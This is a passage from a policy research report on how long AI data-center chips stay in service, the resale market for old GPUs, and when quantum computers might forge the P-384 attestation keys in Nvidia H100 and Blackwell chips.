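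The curbs had barely affected the price indexes. Ornn saw one small dip in short-term rentals when they took effect, and Silicon Data found no effect on demand. B200 rents had risen over the previous three months on both Ornn's and SemiAnalysis's indexes. The head of General Compute, a GPU rental company, estimated that perhaps one gigawatt of computing would return to the market, which he thought was too little to cause a serious glut. One gigawatt is enough to power about 480,000 GB300s at SemiAnalysis's ratio. Patel expects the shortage to continue indefinitely, because each new model can do more useful work and the supply of chips doesn't grow as fast.

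Even in a deep slump, owners might retire fewer chips than one would expect from rental prices alone. Idle data centers would have spare power, so owners would no longer need to remove old chips to make room. An owner with a long lease has to pay for the space anyway, so shutting chips down would save only electricity and upkeep. An A100 that rents for $0.29 an hour and uses $0.05 of power an hour may still be worth running. Goedecke similarly argues that AI providers that run out of money can keep serving customers with their A100s as long as the chips are profitable.

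An owner's bankruptcy wouldn't necessarily take its chips out of service either. CoreWeave's interest payments were four times its operating income in the third quarter of 2026, according to Sean, so a fall in rents could put it in serious trouble. But whoever bought its GPUs from the creditors would probably pay very little for them, and so could profit at rents that had bankrupted CoreWeave.

Much faster chips threaten the old ones more directly. Suppose a new model costs the same $60,000 as a B200 and uses the same power, but does twice the work and rents for twice SemiAnalysis's figure of $6.62. Replacing H100s with it would add about $55,000 a year and repay the cost in 13 months, compared with four years for a B200. Every owner of H100s with a limited power supply would want to replace them at the same time.

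How fast they could do so would depend on how many new chips manufacturers could deliver. SemiAnalysis reports shortages of both advanced chip manufacturing capacity and memory, and Temple 8 expects memory costs to keep raising the price of a replacement. If those shortages ended, the new chips would also lower the price of computing. By Goedecke's ratio, if a Blackwell rented for $2, an A100 would have to rent for $0.40 to compete, which is what it costs to run. At that point, owners with spare power would start switching A100s off too.

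Some of those chips might go back into service. An owner who expects rental prices to recover can leave a switched-off server in its rack, with its keys intact, and restart it when customers return.

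## How long did earlier chips stay in use, and where did they go?

Microsoft and Google kept renting out their older Nvidia GPUs until seven to ten years after launch. AI developers had stopped training their largest models on those chips years earlier. After chips leave the cloud, some owners move them to lighter work and others sell them. In 2024, a group of researchers paid about $200 each for used V100s, a 2017 model, and ran 128 of them for a year.

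### When the clouds withdrew old GPUs

The table covers four Nvidia GPUs and two early TPUs. CUDA is Nvidia's software for programming its GPUs. The dates for frontier training (training the largest models of the day) are upper limits we calculated from an Epoch AI study.

| Chip | Launch | Last frontier model, at the latest | First CUDA version without support | End of rental at Microsoft | End of rental at Google |
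|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| K80 | November 2014 | Mid-2018 | CUDA 12 (December 2022) | September 2023 | May 2024 |
| P100 | April 2016 | End of 2019 | CUDA 13 (August 2025) | September 2023 | September 2026 |
| V100 | May 2017 | End of 2021 | CUDA 13 (August 2025) | September 2025, later in some regions | No date as of September 2026 |
| A100 | May 2020 | End of 2024 | Still supported | Not retired with the V100 | No date as of September 2026 |
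| TPU v2 | May 2017 | End of 2021 | Not applicable | Not offered | No notice by June 2026 |
| TPU v3 | 2018 | 2023 | Not applicable | Not offered | No notice by June 2026 |

Google's GPU dates come from Google Cloud's list of discontinued features and its *NVIDIA P100 end of support*. Microsoft had planned to withdraw the K80 and P100 a year earlier but gave customers more time to move, according to *Migrate your NC and NC_Promo series virtual machines by September 6, 2023* and *Migrate your NCv2 series virtual machines by September 6, 2023*.

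Microsoft withdrew the K80 8.8 years after its launch, the P100 after 7.4 years and the V100 after 8.4. Google kept the K80 until 9.5 years after launch and the P100 until 10.4. Google's three extra years with the P100 suggest that a chip's age alone did not determine when it was retired.

Zeoli's figures of seven years for the K80 and nine for the P100 fit a count from when Google began renting out the chips, but are too low for a count from launch. According to AIwire's *Google Joins Rush to Nvidia Cloud GPUs* (2017), Google offered the K80 as a public trial in February 2017 and the P100 that September, 7.2 and 9.0 years before it withdrew them. Zeoli's figure of eight years for the V100 matches the time from launch to Microsoft's withdrawal of the chip. The count from first rental is probably closer to the cards' actual age, while the count from launch gives their maximum possible age.

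Cloud providers do not always retire their oldest chips first. Google will stop renting out the T4, a 2018 GPU for lighter work, in August 2027, but as of September 2026 it had set no end date for the older V100. Google had recommended the T4 to customers leaving the K80, so some of them will have to move a second time.

These withdrawals can cause sudden drops in the survival curve, as Titan's shutdown did. All of Google's K80 customers lost access on the same day. Microsoft withdrew its V100s more gradually. It set a general date of September 30, 2025, but let customers in three regions continue until the end of February 2026, those in central Canada until March, and those in two US government regions until June.

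The notices do not show what happened to the chips. Microsoft says it periodically retires the hardware behind its older virtual machines, which implies that the GPUs leave its data centers. Google tells customers only that they will lose access, so it could have kept some of the GPUs for its own work.

Software support usually ends before cloud rental does. Nvidia announced in June 2022 that it would stop supporting the K80, and Google kept renting it out for almost two more years. Google also rented out the P100 for a year after Nvidia released a version of CUDA that doesn't work with it. Owners can stay on an older version, but they miss new features and eventually security fixes. "End of support" can also apply to a single software product. For example, Nvidia's *End of Life Notices* list GPUs that have lost support only in software for sharing GPUs among virtual machines.

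### How long chips train the largest models

Epoch AI measured the time from each chip design's release to the publication of the last known frontier model trained on it. It counted a model as frontier if the model was among the ten largest by training compute when it came out. The median was 3.9 years for the V100 and newer designs, with a range of 2.3 to 4.5 years, and 2.6 years for older designs.

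To decide when developers had stopped training frontier models on a chip design, Epoch looked at the gaps between successive frontier models trained on it. For the V100 and newer designs, 95% of the gaps were seven months or less. Epoch therefore assumed this had happened if nobody had published a frontier model trained on the design for seven months, and left out any design with a more recent model.

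The median of 3.9 years is based on only five designs. Epoch found 14 designs that had trained at least one frontier model, and seven of them were older than the V100. It must therefore have left out two recent designs that might still have been in use. Depending on how long those two last, the median for all seven recent designs could be anywhere from 2.3 to 4.5 years.

Epoch could not identify the hardware behind 24 of 88 frontier models. It found that 15 of these would not change the result, but the other nine might. The figures also slightly overstate how long the chips spent on frontier training, because developers publish a model weeks or months after they finish training it.

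Chips can stay in use long after developers stop training frontier models on them. Developers had stopped using V100s for frontier models by about the end of 2021, but Microsoft rented V100s out for nearly four more years and Google for even longer. Developers also keep training smaller models on old chips. When Epoch included every model it considers notable, one design was still in use 6.5 years after its release. But the median across designs fell to 2.1 years, because the wider set included less popular chips that developers soon stopped using.

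Supercomputers have followed the same pattern for decades. *Green HPC* (Benhari, Denneulin and colleagues, 2024) found that 80% of the machines on the Top500, a ranking of the world's fastest supercomputers, drop off the list within two years. But a supercomputer typically runs for five to seven years before its owner upgrades, dismantles or repurposes it. Similarly, frontier training is only part of a chip's life.

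### Old chips at full utilization

In an interview that the venture firm a16z posted on October 29, 2025, Vahdat said that Google's seven- and eight-year-old TPUs have "100 percent utilization" (Patel, Vahdat and Raghuram, 2025, *Building the Real-World Infrastructure for AI, with Google, Cisco & a16z*). He must have meant the TPU v2 and v3, which *Google's Training Supercomputers from TPU v2 to Ironwood* dates to 2017 and 2018 (Jouppi, Lakshmanamurthy and colleagues, 2026).

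Google is keeping these chips even though its newer ones are far more efficient. Ironwood, its 2025 TPU, has about 50 times the peak speed of a TPU v2 in the same number format, and Ironwood systems do roughly 30 times as much computing per watt at peak. An owner short of power would normally want to replace chips that are so much less efficient, so either Google had spare power where the old TPUs were or it could not get enough new ones.

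Google's control of both the hardware and the software may also help old TPUs last. Jouppi and colleagues, who work at Google, explain that every training TPU has kept the basic design of the v2, which makes it easy to reuse software from one generation on the next. This probably makes the old chips cheaper to support. Google Cloud's release notes, *Cloud TPU* (2026), show that developers were still adding experimental features for the v2 and v3 to PyTorch, a popular AI programming tool, in March 2023, when the v2 was nearly six years old. The notes from then until June 2026 contain no announcement that Google has withdrawn either chip, although that doesn't prove customers can still rent one.

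Vahdat did not say how many old TPUs remain. His remark would be true of a single 256-chip TPU v2 system, or of tens of thousands of chips. According to Google Cloud, Google made more than 100,000 of its earliest TPUs, after expecting to make fewer than 10,000.

Vahdat also had a reason to stress how busy the old TPUs were. Google rents out TPUs and is spending heavily on new ones, so it benefits if investors believe that demand is still far ahead of supply. He cited the old TPUs as evidence of this when a16z's interviewer asked where the industry was in its cycle of spending on AI infrastructure.

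Nvidia's statement that six-year-old A100s are fully utilized has the same two weaknesses, because Nvidia sells the chips and the statement covers only those still running. Amazon's claim that it has never retired an A100 server is more informative because it covers every A100 server the company has deployed. Matt Garman, who runs Amazon's cloud business, made the claim on February 3, 2026, and added that the company's A100s were completely sold out, according to Fintool's *AWS CEO Matt Garman* (2026). Amazon also profits from renting out the chips, but a false claim about its own retirements would be riskier than a vague one about demand.

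Even so, Garman's claim does not show that A100s last six years, because many of them were made well after the model was released. Goedecke notes that Nvidia made A100s from 2020 to 2024. If Amazon bought its A100s evenly over that period, their average age when Garman spoke was about three and a half years, and fewer than a fifth were five years old. The claim is therefore good evidence that owners keep A100 servers for three or four years, but only weak evidence about what happens after that.

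### Lighter work and second owners

Some owners plan from the start to reuse their older chips. IDRIS, the French research center that runs the Jean Zay supercomputer, uses GPUs intensively for five or six years and then moves them to less demanding work for several more, according to *Life Cycle Assessment of Pre-training the Lucie 7B Open-Source Large Language Model* (Léobet, Lavallée and Lorré, 2026). The paper assumes a ten-year life for Jean Zay's 1,456 H100s, which IDRIS installed in 2024, so they would run until 2034.

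IDRIS has an environmental reason to keep chips for so long. French electricity is low-carbon, so manufacturing the hardware accounts for almost half of the H100 system's yearly emissions. Spreading the manufacturing emissions over more years of use is one of the few ways left to reduce that yearly figure. A commercial cloud would have less reason to keep old chips, particularly if they were taking up power that new ones could use.

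Other chips go to new owners. *DumpsterCluster* (Cao, Guo and colleagues, 2026) describes a system built entirely from second-hand parts, including the used V100s, processors, motherboards and network cards. The system cost about $32,000 in 2024, roughly the price of one new H100. By March 2026, the same system would have cost $22,000, including $7,680 for the 128 GPUs.

The cluster was useful for some work. It ran a small language model 3.6 times as fast as a single B200, but it ran a model nearly nine times as large only about 4% as fast as a system with eight B200s. Electricity for the large model cost $0.07 to $0.28 per million tokens, depending on local prices, while a commercial provider charged $0.88. An owner with cheap power could therefore still make money from GPUs that cost almost nothing.

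Age did not make the cluster unusable either. Only one of its 128 GPUs failed permanently in a year, although Cao and colleagues had tested them beforehand and discarded the weak ones.

How long data-center GPUs stay with their first owners varies. Cao and colleagues write that owners typically replace them after about three years, when the warranties end, but the cloud withdrawal dates show that some owners keep them longer. Dealers were selling V100s in bulk for about $200 in 2024, when Microsoft and Google were still renting them out, so some V100s must have left their first owners well before the big clouds withdrew theirs.

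### How strong is the resale market?

Used prices have fallen a long way. By March 2026, a V100 that cost $10,000 new sold for $60, and an A100 with 40 gigabytes of memory had dropped from $12,000 to $1,900. Cao and colleagues describe the decline with

P(t) = P₀ × exp(−(t/τ)^β),

where P₀ is the launch price, t is the time since launch, τ sets how long the decline takes and β determines its shape. If β is above 1, the yearly percentage loss grows as the chip ages. They estimate β at 2.43 for the V100 and 4.66 for the A100.

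The formula fits past prices closely, but its predictions are hard to believe. With τ at 61.7 months, an A100 would be worth about $280 in March 2027 and $10 in March 2028, even though A100s rented for more than a dollar an hour in late 2026. The A100 curve relies on online listings from only the last few years, because few used cards were on sale before then.

Scarcity can affect a used chip's price more than age does. Philpot reports in *Used GPUs for AI* that in mid-2024, when new H100s were hard to get, used ones sold for as much as $50,000, above the retail price of $25,000 to $40,000. Cao and colleagues put the price of a used H100 at $18,500 in March 2026.

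Nvidia has cited the second-hand market to defend long depreciation schedules. When asked how long its chips last, a spokesperson said owners redeploy them for inference, scientific computing and other work in different kinds of data centers. Princeton CITP replied in late 2025 that this market is too weak to support a schedule of five or six years.

Its first reason is that there are too few buyers. Nvidia's data-center business took in more than $115 billion a year, but most companies that use AI rent computing power and would have no use for a rack of old GPUs. Running one takes power, cooling and expertise, and the businesses that have these are mostly the ones trying to sell their old chips.

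CITP also expects new chips to arrive faster than buyers can absorb the old ones. It compares this to Tesla's price cuts on new cars, after which used Teslas lost 25% to 30% of their value a year. Nvidia has not cut its prices, but a new chip that does more work for the same money similarly lowers the value of the old one. As evidence that this was already happening, CITP cites a fall of about 70% in H100 rents from their peak. It concludes that H100s and A100s were earning little more than they cost to run.

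The evidence on rents has since weakened. CITP quoted $2.10 an hour for the H100 in December 2025. By late November 2026, the rent was about 40% higher. Even the $1.35 an hour CITP quoted for the A100 was more than three times Zeoli's estimate of the running cost. CITP's warning about a glut could still prove right when the shortage ends.

Alpine Macro's arguments about inference and Chinese demand also count against CITP's doubts about buyers. Ma's article on those arguments also cites Yardeni Research, which thinks networks could link unused GPUs in homes, offices, universities and cryptocurrency-mining servers, though it could not say how many GPUs anyone was linking this way. Cao and colleagues' cluster shows that buyers exist outside the large data centers, but it has only 128 GPUs, while Nvidia shipped more than three million to data centers in 2023.

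A weak resale market gives the attrition hypothesis little support. CITP expects old chips to still find buyers, but at low prices. Low prices may persuade the first owner to keep a chip, or let someone buy it who could not have afforded it new, and in both cases the chip stays in service. The hypothesis requires owners to scrap chips in large numbers, which makes sense only when buyers will pay less than it costs to remove, test and ship them.

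Sales to China could also make old chips harder to count. If Chinese buyers turn to the black market, as Alpine Macro expects, the sellers will want to avoid leaving records. Buyers of smuggled GPUs are also unlikely to get warranty replacements from Nvidia, so they have more reason to repair faulty chips.

### Which retired chips are really gone?

Companies that dispose of old equipment must protect the data on it. Compute Law Blog advises owners of retired GPUs to follow US government guidance on wiping data, obey electronic waste rules and check export controls before selling abroad. It mentions that the bank Morgan Stanley paid $155 million in fines and settlements over a decommissioning failure. Penalties of that size could lead a cautious company to shred equipment it might otherwise have sold.

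That reason applies more to a server's storage drives than to its GPUs. A GPU's main memory loses its contents when the power goes off, so a company can destroy the drives and still sell the GPUs. Wiping the data leaves the device key in place, so a second-hand H100 can still prove it is genuine.

An owner can do several things with an old chip, and only some of them reduce the number in service worldwide.

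| What the owner does | Does it leave the owner's fleet? | Does it leave the world's fleet? |
|---|---|---|
| Stops renting it out but uses it internally | No | No |
| Moves it to lighter work | No | No |
| Switches it off and stores it as a spare | Yes, for now | Yes, for now |
| Sells it in working order | Yes | No, if the buyer runs it |
| Sells the server for parts | Yes | Only if nobody reuses the GPU |
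| Shreds or recycles it | Yes | Yes |

Suppose a company buys 100 GPUs and has removed 80 of them after eight years. It scrapped 40 and sold the other 40 in working order, and 30 of those sold are still running. The company's records show 20% of the original GPUs in service, but 50% are still in use when the sold ones are included. Cloud withdrawal notices are even less informative than the company's records, because they don't include the number of GPUs removed, sold or scrapped.

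## When could the attestation keys be forged?

A quantum computer able to forge AI chips' attestation signatures could plausibly exist sometime between about 2030 and the 2040s. Nvidia's H100 uses 384-bit elliptic-curve keys, and its Blackwell successors probably do too. No chipmaker appears to have documented a shipping AI chip that signs its attestations with a post-quantum algorithm, one designed to resist quantum computers. A mathematical discovery could make forgery possible sooner.

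### Which signatures the chips use

The H100 has the best documentation. *Confidential Compute on NVIDIA Hopper H100* (Nertney, 2023) describes a unique "ECC-384" key that Nvidia burns into each chip's fuses. ECC stands for elliptic-curve cryptography, and 384 is the key's length in bits. The curve is almost certainly P-384, a US government standard. Nvidia documents its use in related hardware, with the signature algorithm ECDSA. Any other 384-bit curve would also be vulnerable to Shor's algorithm.

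Nertney calls the H100 the first GPU to support confidential computing, which protects data while a chip is working on it and relies on attestation. For the A100's generation, Nvidia added only an external microcontroller to check the GPU's firmware. The count of vulnerable Nvidia GPUs therefore starts with the H100s shipped in 2022. A100s, V100s and older chips are excluded, but their records help estimate how long H100s will last.

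NVIDIA's *Hardware-Rooted AI Security That Won’t Slow You Down* says Blackwell GPUs also have a private signing key fused at the factory, but it doesn't name the algorithm. Nertney and Mandakolathur's paper on Hopper and Blackwell treats such details as out of scope. But NVIDIA's *Blackwell Single GPU Attestation Example* describes the process as identical to Hopper's and says customers don't need to change their code.

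More evidence comes from the switch trays that connect the GPUs in a rack of GB200s, a Blackwell product. Nvidia's *Switch System Attestation View* lists five components that attest to their own firmware or settings, and all five sign with ECDSA P-384. The GPUs in the same rack probably do too, but this is an inference, because Nvidia's software could handle two kinds of signature without customers having to change anything.

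The signature algorithm that Rubin, the generation after Blackwell, will use for attestation is unknown. NVIDIA (2026) advertised hardware-level attestation for a whole rack and planned to begin production shipments in the fall of 2026, but did not name the algorithm.

A "post-quantum" label on a device may not cover its attestation. PNY's datasheet *NVIDIA ConnectX-9 SuperNIC* lists post-quantum support for secure boot and firmware updates on the ConnectX-9, a network card used with Rubin. It lists attestation separately, using versions 1.1 and 1.2 of SPDM, a standard for the messages devices exchange to authenticate each other. Both versions came out before the US published its post-quantum signature standards in 2024.

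A device needs only the manufacturer's public key to check its firmware, but to attest, it must sign with its own secret key. A card can therefore reject firmware with a forged signature while still proving its own identity with an elliptic-curve key. Even the firmware protection may depend on which version a customer buys. NVIDIA's user manual gives "PQC Ready" cards separate part numbers. It lists one of them as a prototype and a similar card without the label as being in mass production.

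Less is public about other manufacturers. AMD (2026) promised "advanced security" when it launched its MI400 accelerators, but did not name an algorithm. It has documented a certificate chain for its EPYC server processors. These are not AI accelerators, but they can still matter because Nvidia's remote attestation service checks the GPU's report together with one from the host processor. Google does not appear to have said which signatures, if any, its TPUs use for attestation.

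| Chip | Attestation signature | Evidence |
|---|---|---|
| Nvidia Hopper | 384-bit elliptic curve, almost certainly ECDSA P-384 | Nvidia documents the key type and length |
| Nvidia Blackwell | Probably the same | Identical attestation process, and P-384 in GB200 switch trays |
| Nvidia Rubin | Unknown | Nvidia advertises attestation without naming an algorithm |
| AMD MI400 | Unknown | AMD advertises security features only in general terms |
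| Google TPUs | Unknown | No algorithm apparently published |

Chipmakers could build post-quantum attestation into future chips. CHIPS Alliance (2025), an industry group, presented Caliptra 2.0, an open design for the part of a chip that establishes its identity, which supports ML-DSA, one of the new US post-quantum signature standards. But manufacturers have to build this circuitry into a chip and cannot add it to chips that have already shipped.

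### What a quantum computer would need

An elliptic-curve public key is a point Q on the curve, calculated from a fixed point G and a secret number d:

Q = dG.

Calculating Q from d is easy, but finding d from Q is hard. For a well-chosen curve with keys of n bits, the best publicly known method for ordinary computers takes about 2^(n/2) steps, or 2^128 for a 256-bit key and 2^192 for a 384-bit key. Both are far more than ordinary computers can perform. Shor's algorithm needs vastly fewer steps, but only a quantum computer can run it.

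Quantum computers calculate with qubits, which are very prone to error. Engineers therefore combine many physical qubits into one logical qubit and correct errors as they occur. This error correction accounts for most of the physical qubits in an estimate.

*Securing Elliptic Curve Cryptocurrencies against Quantum Vulnerabilities* (Babbush, Zalcman and colleagues, March 2026) estimates what it would take to break a 256-bit key of the kind Bitcoin uses. One version of the calculation needs at most 1,200 logical qubits and 90 million Toffoli gates, the operations that account for most of the running time. Another needs up to 1,450 logical qubits but only 70 million Toffoli gates. Either could run in minutes on fewer than 500,000 superconducting physical qubits, assuming about one operation in a thousand goes wrong. *Safeguarding cryptocurrency by disclosing quantum vulnerabilities responsibly*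 (Babbush and Neven, 2026) describes this as a roughly 20-fold reduction in the number of physical qubits needed.

The Google team published a zero-knowledge proof instead of the circuits, so others can verify that the circuits exist without seeing them. The team later revised the paper to fix a software bug that could have let someone fake such a proof.

On the same day, the California company Oratomic published its own estimates for a computer that uses individual atoms as qubits. According to Physics World's *New findings shorten the road to cryptographically relevant quantum computers*, a machine with 26,000 atoms could break a 256-bit key in ten days, while one with 10,000 atoms would take three years.

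Oratomic's numbers are much lower mainly because it assumes a more efficient method of error correction. Google's method usually needs hundreds or thousands of physical qubits for each logical qubit, while Oratomic's typically needs about ten, and sometimes as few as two. Oratomic's method requires qubits to interact over long distances. Atoms suit it because operators can rearrange them, but atoms compute more slowly than superconducting circuits.

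These figures are for 256-bit keys, so we have to scale them up for the H100's 384-bit keys. Shor's algorithm holds several n-bit numbers in memory, so the number of logical qubits grows roughly in proportion to n. The number of point additions also grows with n, and the number of gates needed for the multiplications in each one grows roughly with n², so the total number of gates grows roughly with n³. Going from 256 to 384 bits multiplies the qubits by 1.5 and the gates by 1.5³, or about 3.4.

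| Design | Qubits for 256 bits | Time for 256 bits | Qubits for 384 bits, scaled | Time for 384 bits, scaled |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Google | 500,000 | 18 minutes | 750,000 | 1 hour |
| Oratomic, faster | 26,000 | 10 days | 39,000 | 5 weeks |
| Oratomic, smaller | 10,000 | 3 years | 15,000 | 10 years |

Our scaled figures are rough estimates and may be somewhat low, since a longer calculation also needs better error correction. Google's circuits are for a particular 256-bit curve, and outsiders can't adapt them to P-384 and count the gates because the circuits are secret.

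Going from 256-bit keys to the 384-bit keys of P-384 makes breaking a key 2^64 times harder for an ordinary computer, or about 18 billion billion times, but adds little protection against a quantum computer. A quantum computer that could break P-384 would probably need to be only moderately larger than one that could break 256-bit keys.

P-384 may even be broken before RSA-2048, a common form of RSA with 2,048-bit keys, although P-384 is harder for ordinary computers to break. Oratomic estimates that a quantum computer with 100,000 atoms would take 97 days to break RSA-2048. That is 9.7 million atom-days, compared with about 1.3 million for P-384.

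Speed matters less for forging attestations than for intercepting Bitcoin payments. A Bitcoin thief has about ten minutes to find the key, which rules out slow machines. The H100's device key never changes, so a forger could spend five weeks finding it and then use it for as long as verifiers accept it.

### How close are today's machines?

Google's best processor, Willow, has 105 physical qubits, and the scaled estimate for P-384 requires about 7,000 times as many. The largest array of atoms has 6,100, about a sixth of what Oratomic's faster design would need for P-384. But nobody had used that array for computation when Physics World described it. A forger would have to make tens of thousands of atoms perform hundreds of millions of operations under constant error correction, which is much harder than holding them in place.

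Maria Violaris, a physicist at Oxford Quantum Circuits, told Physics World that the smaller of Oratomic's two designs mostly combines elements that laboratories have already demonstrated separately. The faster design depends on innovations that don't exist yet. The smaller design would take about ten years to break each P-384 key.

The requirements have been falling even without better hardware. Several years ago, experts thought breaking RSA-2048 would take tens of millions of physical qubits. The estimate dropped to one million in 2025 and 100,000 by February 2026. Physics World gives Oratomic's 10,000 as the newest figure, but a machine of that size would need 120 years to break RSA-2048, so that figure isn't a practical comparison.

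Qubit counts may not give much warning either. Google's researchers caution against expecting gradual progress, because the field advances by overcoming particular obstacles to scaling. A laboratory could spend years on machines of a few hundred qubits, then quickly build much larger ones once it solved the problem holding it back.

### A range of dates

Mosca and Piani surveyed 32 experts in 2024 for the Global Risk Institute, a Canadian research organization. They asked how likely it was that by 2034 a quantum computer would be able to break RSA-2048 in 24 hours. The experts answered with ranges of probability, and the average estimate was between 19% and 34%, depending on which value one picks from each range.

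P-384 could become breakable earlier than the survey implies. Breaking it seems to take a smaller quantum computer than breaking RSA-2048, and a forger can spend more than a day on it. The survey also predates the resource estimates of 2025 and 2026. AI could speed up the building of quantum computers further. Doroz (2025), in *Accelerated Quantum Supercomputing and Post-Quantum Cryptography*, a talk for Nvidia, lists circuit design, calibration and control among AI's uses in this work.

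Company plans also point to the 2030s. IBM's 2025 roadmap includes a machine for 2033 with 2,000 logical qubits that can run a billion operations. By our scaling, Google's method would need about 1,800 logical qubits and 300 million Toffoli gates to break P-384, so IBM's machine could be roughly large enough. But the roadmap is a goal set by a company that wants to attract customers and investors, and nobody has yet built a machine close to this size.

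We therefore take 2030 as an early date, 2035 as a middle one and 2040 as a late one. The early date would require solving several engineering problems quickly, and a date after 2040 is also possible. The first machine able to forge the keys will probably belong to a large company or a government. Most potential forgers would have to wait longer, but a government trying to evade an AI agreement might not.

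Organizations set migration deadlines to manage risk, though people often quote them as forecasts. Google aims to move to post-quantum cryptography by 2029, but that doesn't mean it expects a capable quantum computer that year. An organization that waited until the predicted date would finish too late if the computer arrived even slightly early. Lily Chen of NIST, the US standards agency, told Physics World that starting now is "a necessary risk management strategy".

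Under NIST's timetable, as Doroz presented it in January 2025, the agency would discourage RSA and elliptic-curve signatures with 112 bits of strength from 2030 and disallow them in 2035. (A strength of 112 bits means that the best attack with an ordinary computer takes about 2^112 steps.) Signatures with at least 128 bits, including P-384 signatures, which have 192, would face only the 2035 deadline. A US agency that followed that deadline would have to stop relying on the chips' P-384 attestations even if nobody could yet forge them with a quantum computer.

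### A break without a quantum computer

Mathematicians sometimes break a cryptographic method with ordinary computers. *An Efficient Key Recovery Attack on SIDH* (Castryck and Decru, 2022) describes a way to recover secret keys in SIKE, a key-exchange method that NIST was considering as a post-quantum standard. Castryck and Decru's program broke the smallest proposed version in about an hour on a single processor core.

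SIKE had been public since 2017 and had reached the fourth round of NIST's selection process, so years of expert review had not revealed the weakness.

The attack on SIKE doesn't work on P-384 signatures because it relied on extra information that SIKE's users had to publish, and ECDSA has no equivalent. Researchers have also had much longer to look for weaknesses in elliptic-curve cryptography, which dates from 1985, than in SIKE.

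P-384 could also be broken without a quantum computer. The dates above assume that a forger needs a very large quantum computer, which takes years to build and which outsiders might notice. A mathematical attack could run on existing computers, and its discoverer could keep it secret. We can't predict when someone might discover such an attack, but it could happen before 2030.

The length of P-384 keys would help more against an attack of this kind. Suppose a new method cut the exponent in the number of steps by a third. Breaking a 256-bit key would then take about 2^85 steps instead of 2^128, and a very well-funded attacker might be able to do that. Breaking a 384-bit key would take about 2^128 steps, as many as a 256-bit key takes now. A more powerful method could break both.

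### Why an issuer's key matters more than a device key

Keys higher in the certificate chain are more valuable to a forger than a device key, because they certify other keys. In an H100's chain, as Gu and colleagues describe it, a key called the provisioner signs the device's certificate. The chip model's key and Nvidia's root key are above the provisioner.

| Key a forger controls | What the forger could fake |
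|---|---|
| Attestation key | Reports from one chip running particular firmware |
| Device key | Reports from one chip with any firmware |
| Provisioner key | Identities for any number of chips under that provisioner |
| Model key | New provisioners for that model, and chips under them |
| Root key | Every certificate below the root |

A forger with a provisioner key would not need any real H100s, so retiring them all would not prevent forgery while verifiers still accepted the old chain. It is unclear how many H100s share a provisioner. For its switch trays, Nvidia has several issuing authorities for each manufacturing facility, according to its *TPM Certificates* (2026). With that arrangement, one issuing key would normally cover only part of a factory's output, though that could still be many devices.

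A slow quantum computer could impersonate many more chips by breaking a provisioner key than by breaking device keys one at a time. At five weeks per key, it could break about ten device keys a year. Even at one hour per key, it would need more than 11 years to impersonate 100,000 chips this way. Breaking a single provisioner key would allow the same fraud within weeks or hours, depending on the machine's speed.

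Issuers' keys are also easier to steal than device keys. Nertney explains that Nvidia destroys every copy of an H100's private device key outside the chip during manufacturing. An issuer has to keep its private key available as long as it signs new certificates, so a thief or a dishonest employee might obtain it without breaking any cryptography.

Nvidia can revoke a certificate if it learns of a forgery. Revoking one device's certificate affects one owner, but revoking a provisioner's certificate would also make every genuine chip under it fail attestation until Nvidia gave those chips new certificates.

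Issuers' keys are easier to replace than device keys because they aren't inside the chips. An H100 supplies only the two lowest certificates in its chain, while the driver supplies the other three. Nvidia also keeps the public half of every device key, so it could sign new certificates for those keys with a post-quantum algorithm and distribute them online, without anyone touching the chips. Verifiers would need new software that accepted only the new certificates. We know of no announced plan to do this, but it would stop a forger from passing off nonexistent chips as real, even if the old root key had already been broken.

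A forger could still break the device keys one at a time, including those of scrapped chips if Nvidia had also given those chips new certificates. Nvidia could exclude scrapped chips only if it knew which ones they were, and owners have no obvious reason to tell it.

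## How many vulnerable chips would still be running by then?

Millions of vulnerable chips would probably still be running by then, unless AI chips last only about three years. If half of each cohort leaves service within six years and Nvidia ships its last vulnerable chips in 2028, about 22 million vulnerable chips would still be running in 2032 and 7 million in 2035. If the last ones shipped in 2026 instead, the figures would be 5 million and 0.8 million. These are illustrations rather than forecasts, because nobody has published how fast AI chips leave service and future shipments are a guess.

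### How many chips ship each year

Nvidia doesn't publish its yearly chip shipments, so Epoch AI estimates them from revenue. It takes Nvidia's quarterly revenue from AI computing hardware, divides it among chip models using comments from earnings calls, and divides each model's revenue by an estimated price. This gives totals of 4.3 million Hoppers (mostly H100s and H200s) and 2.54 million Blackwells through October 2025, excluding versions made for China.

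Huang disclosed figures of 4 million Hoppers and 6 million Blackwells for the same period, also excluding China. He counted the two pieces of silicon in each Blackwell separately, so his 6 million Blackwells are 3 million chips. Epoch AI's estimate is about 7% too high for Hopper and 15% too low for Blackwell by these figures, but its combined total of 6.8 million is much closer to Nvidia's 7 million. Epoch AI may have credited some Blackwell revenue to Hopper, which would explain part of both errors. The split between the two hardly affects the count of vulnerable chips, since Hopper is vulnerable and Blackwell probably is too.

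The cohort model also needs a sales figure for each year. Epoch AI estimates, in its separate work on chip ownership, that about 2.7 million Hopper chips were sold in 2024. We estimated sales for the other years from Epoch AI's figures for chip revenue and prices, and rounded the results.

| Year | Vulnerable Nvidia chips shipped | Basis |
|---|---|---|
| 2022 and 2023 | 1 million | Hopper revenue at about $31,000 a chip |
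| 2024 | 3 million | 2.7 million Hoppers and the first Blackwells |
| 2025 | 4 million | The rest of the total through October, plus two more months |
| 2026 | 6 million | Assumed growth of 50% a year |
| 2027 | 9 million | Same |
| 2028 | 13.5 million | Same |

The number of chips grew by only about a third from 2024 to 2025, although Epoch AI estimates that the computing capacity Nvidia shipped almost tripled. Capacity grew faster because Blackwells are much more powerful than Hoppers. Our assumption of 50% growth is faster than the rise in chip numbers in 2025 but much slower than the rise in capacity.

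The table leaves out some chips that may be vulnerable. Nvidia sold about a million H20s, a weaker Hopper for the Chinese market, in 2024. It sold another $4.6 billion worth in the spring of 2025, or roughly 400,000 at Epoch AI's estimated price. H20s presumably have the same kind of key as other Hoppers. The table also omits other manufacturers' chips because it is unclear how they attest. Amazon had received about 1.4 million of its Trainium2 chips by early 2026, and Google's supplier Broadcom shipped roughly 800,000 TPUs in the third quarter of 2026, according to Josh You's *Broadcom TPU shipments doubled to 2M H100-equivalents*.

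### From shipments to survivors

Epoch AI does not subtract retired chips, so its totals are for chips sold. It assumes that a chip's typical lifespan is likely three to six years, and uses this range only to justify starting its count in 2022.

To estimate survivors, we define a chip's typical life, L, as the age by which half of its cohort has left service, and use the survival curve

S(a) = 0.5^((a/L)³),

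where a is the chip's age in years. If L is six years, 92% of a cohort is still in service after three years, 50% after six, 10% after nine and 0.4% after 12. Few chips leave early, and most leave within a few years of the typical life. That fits the low replacement rates on Delta and the cloud companies' habit of withdrawing a whole model at once, but the exponent of 3 is our choice and nobody has measured it.

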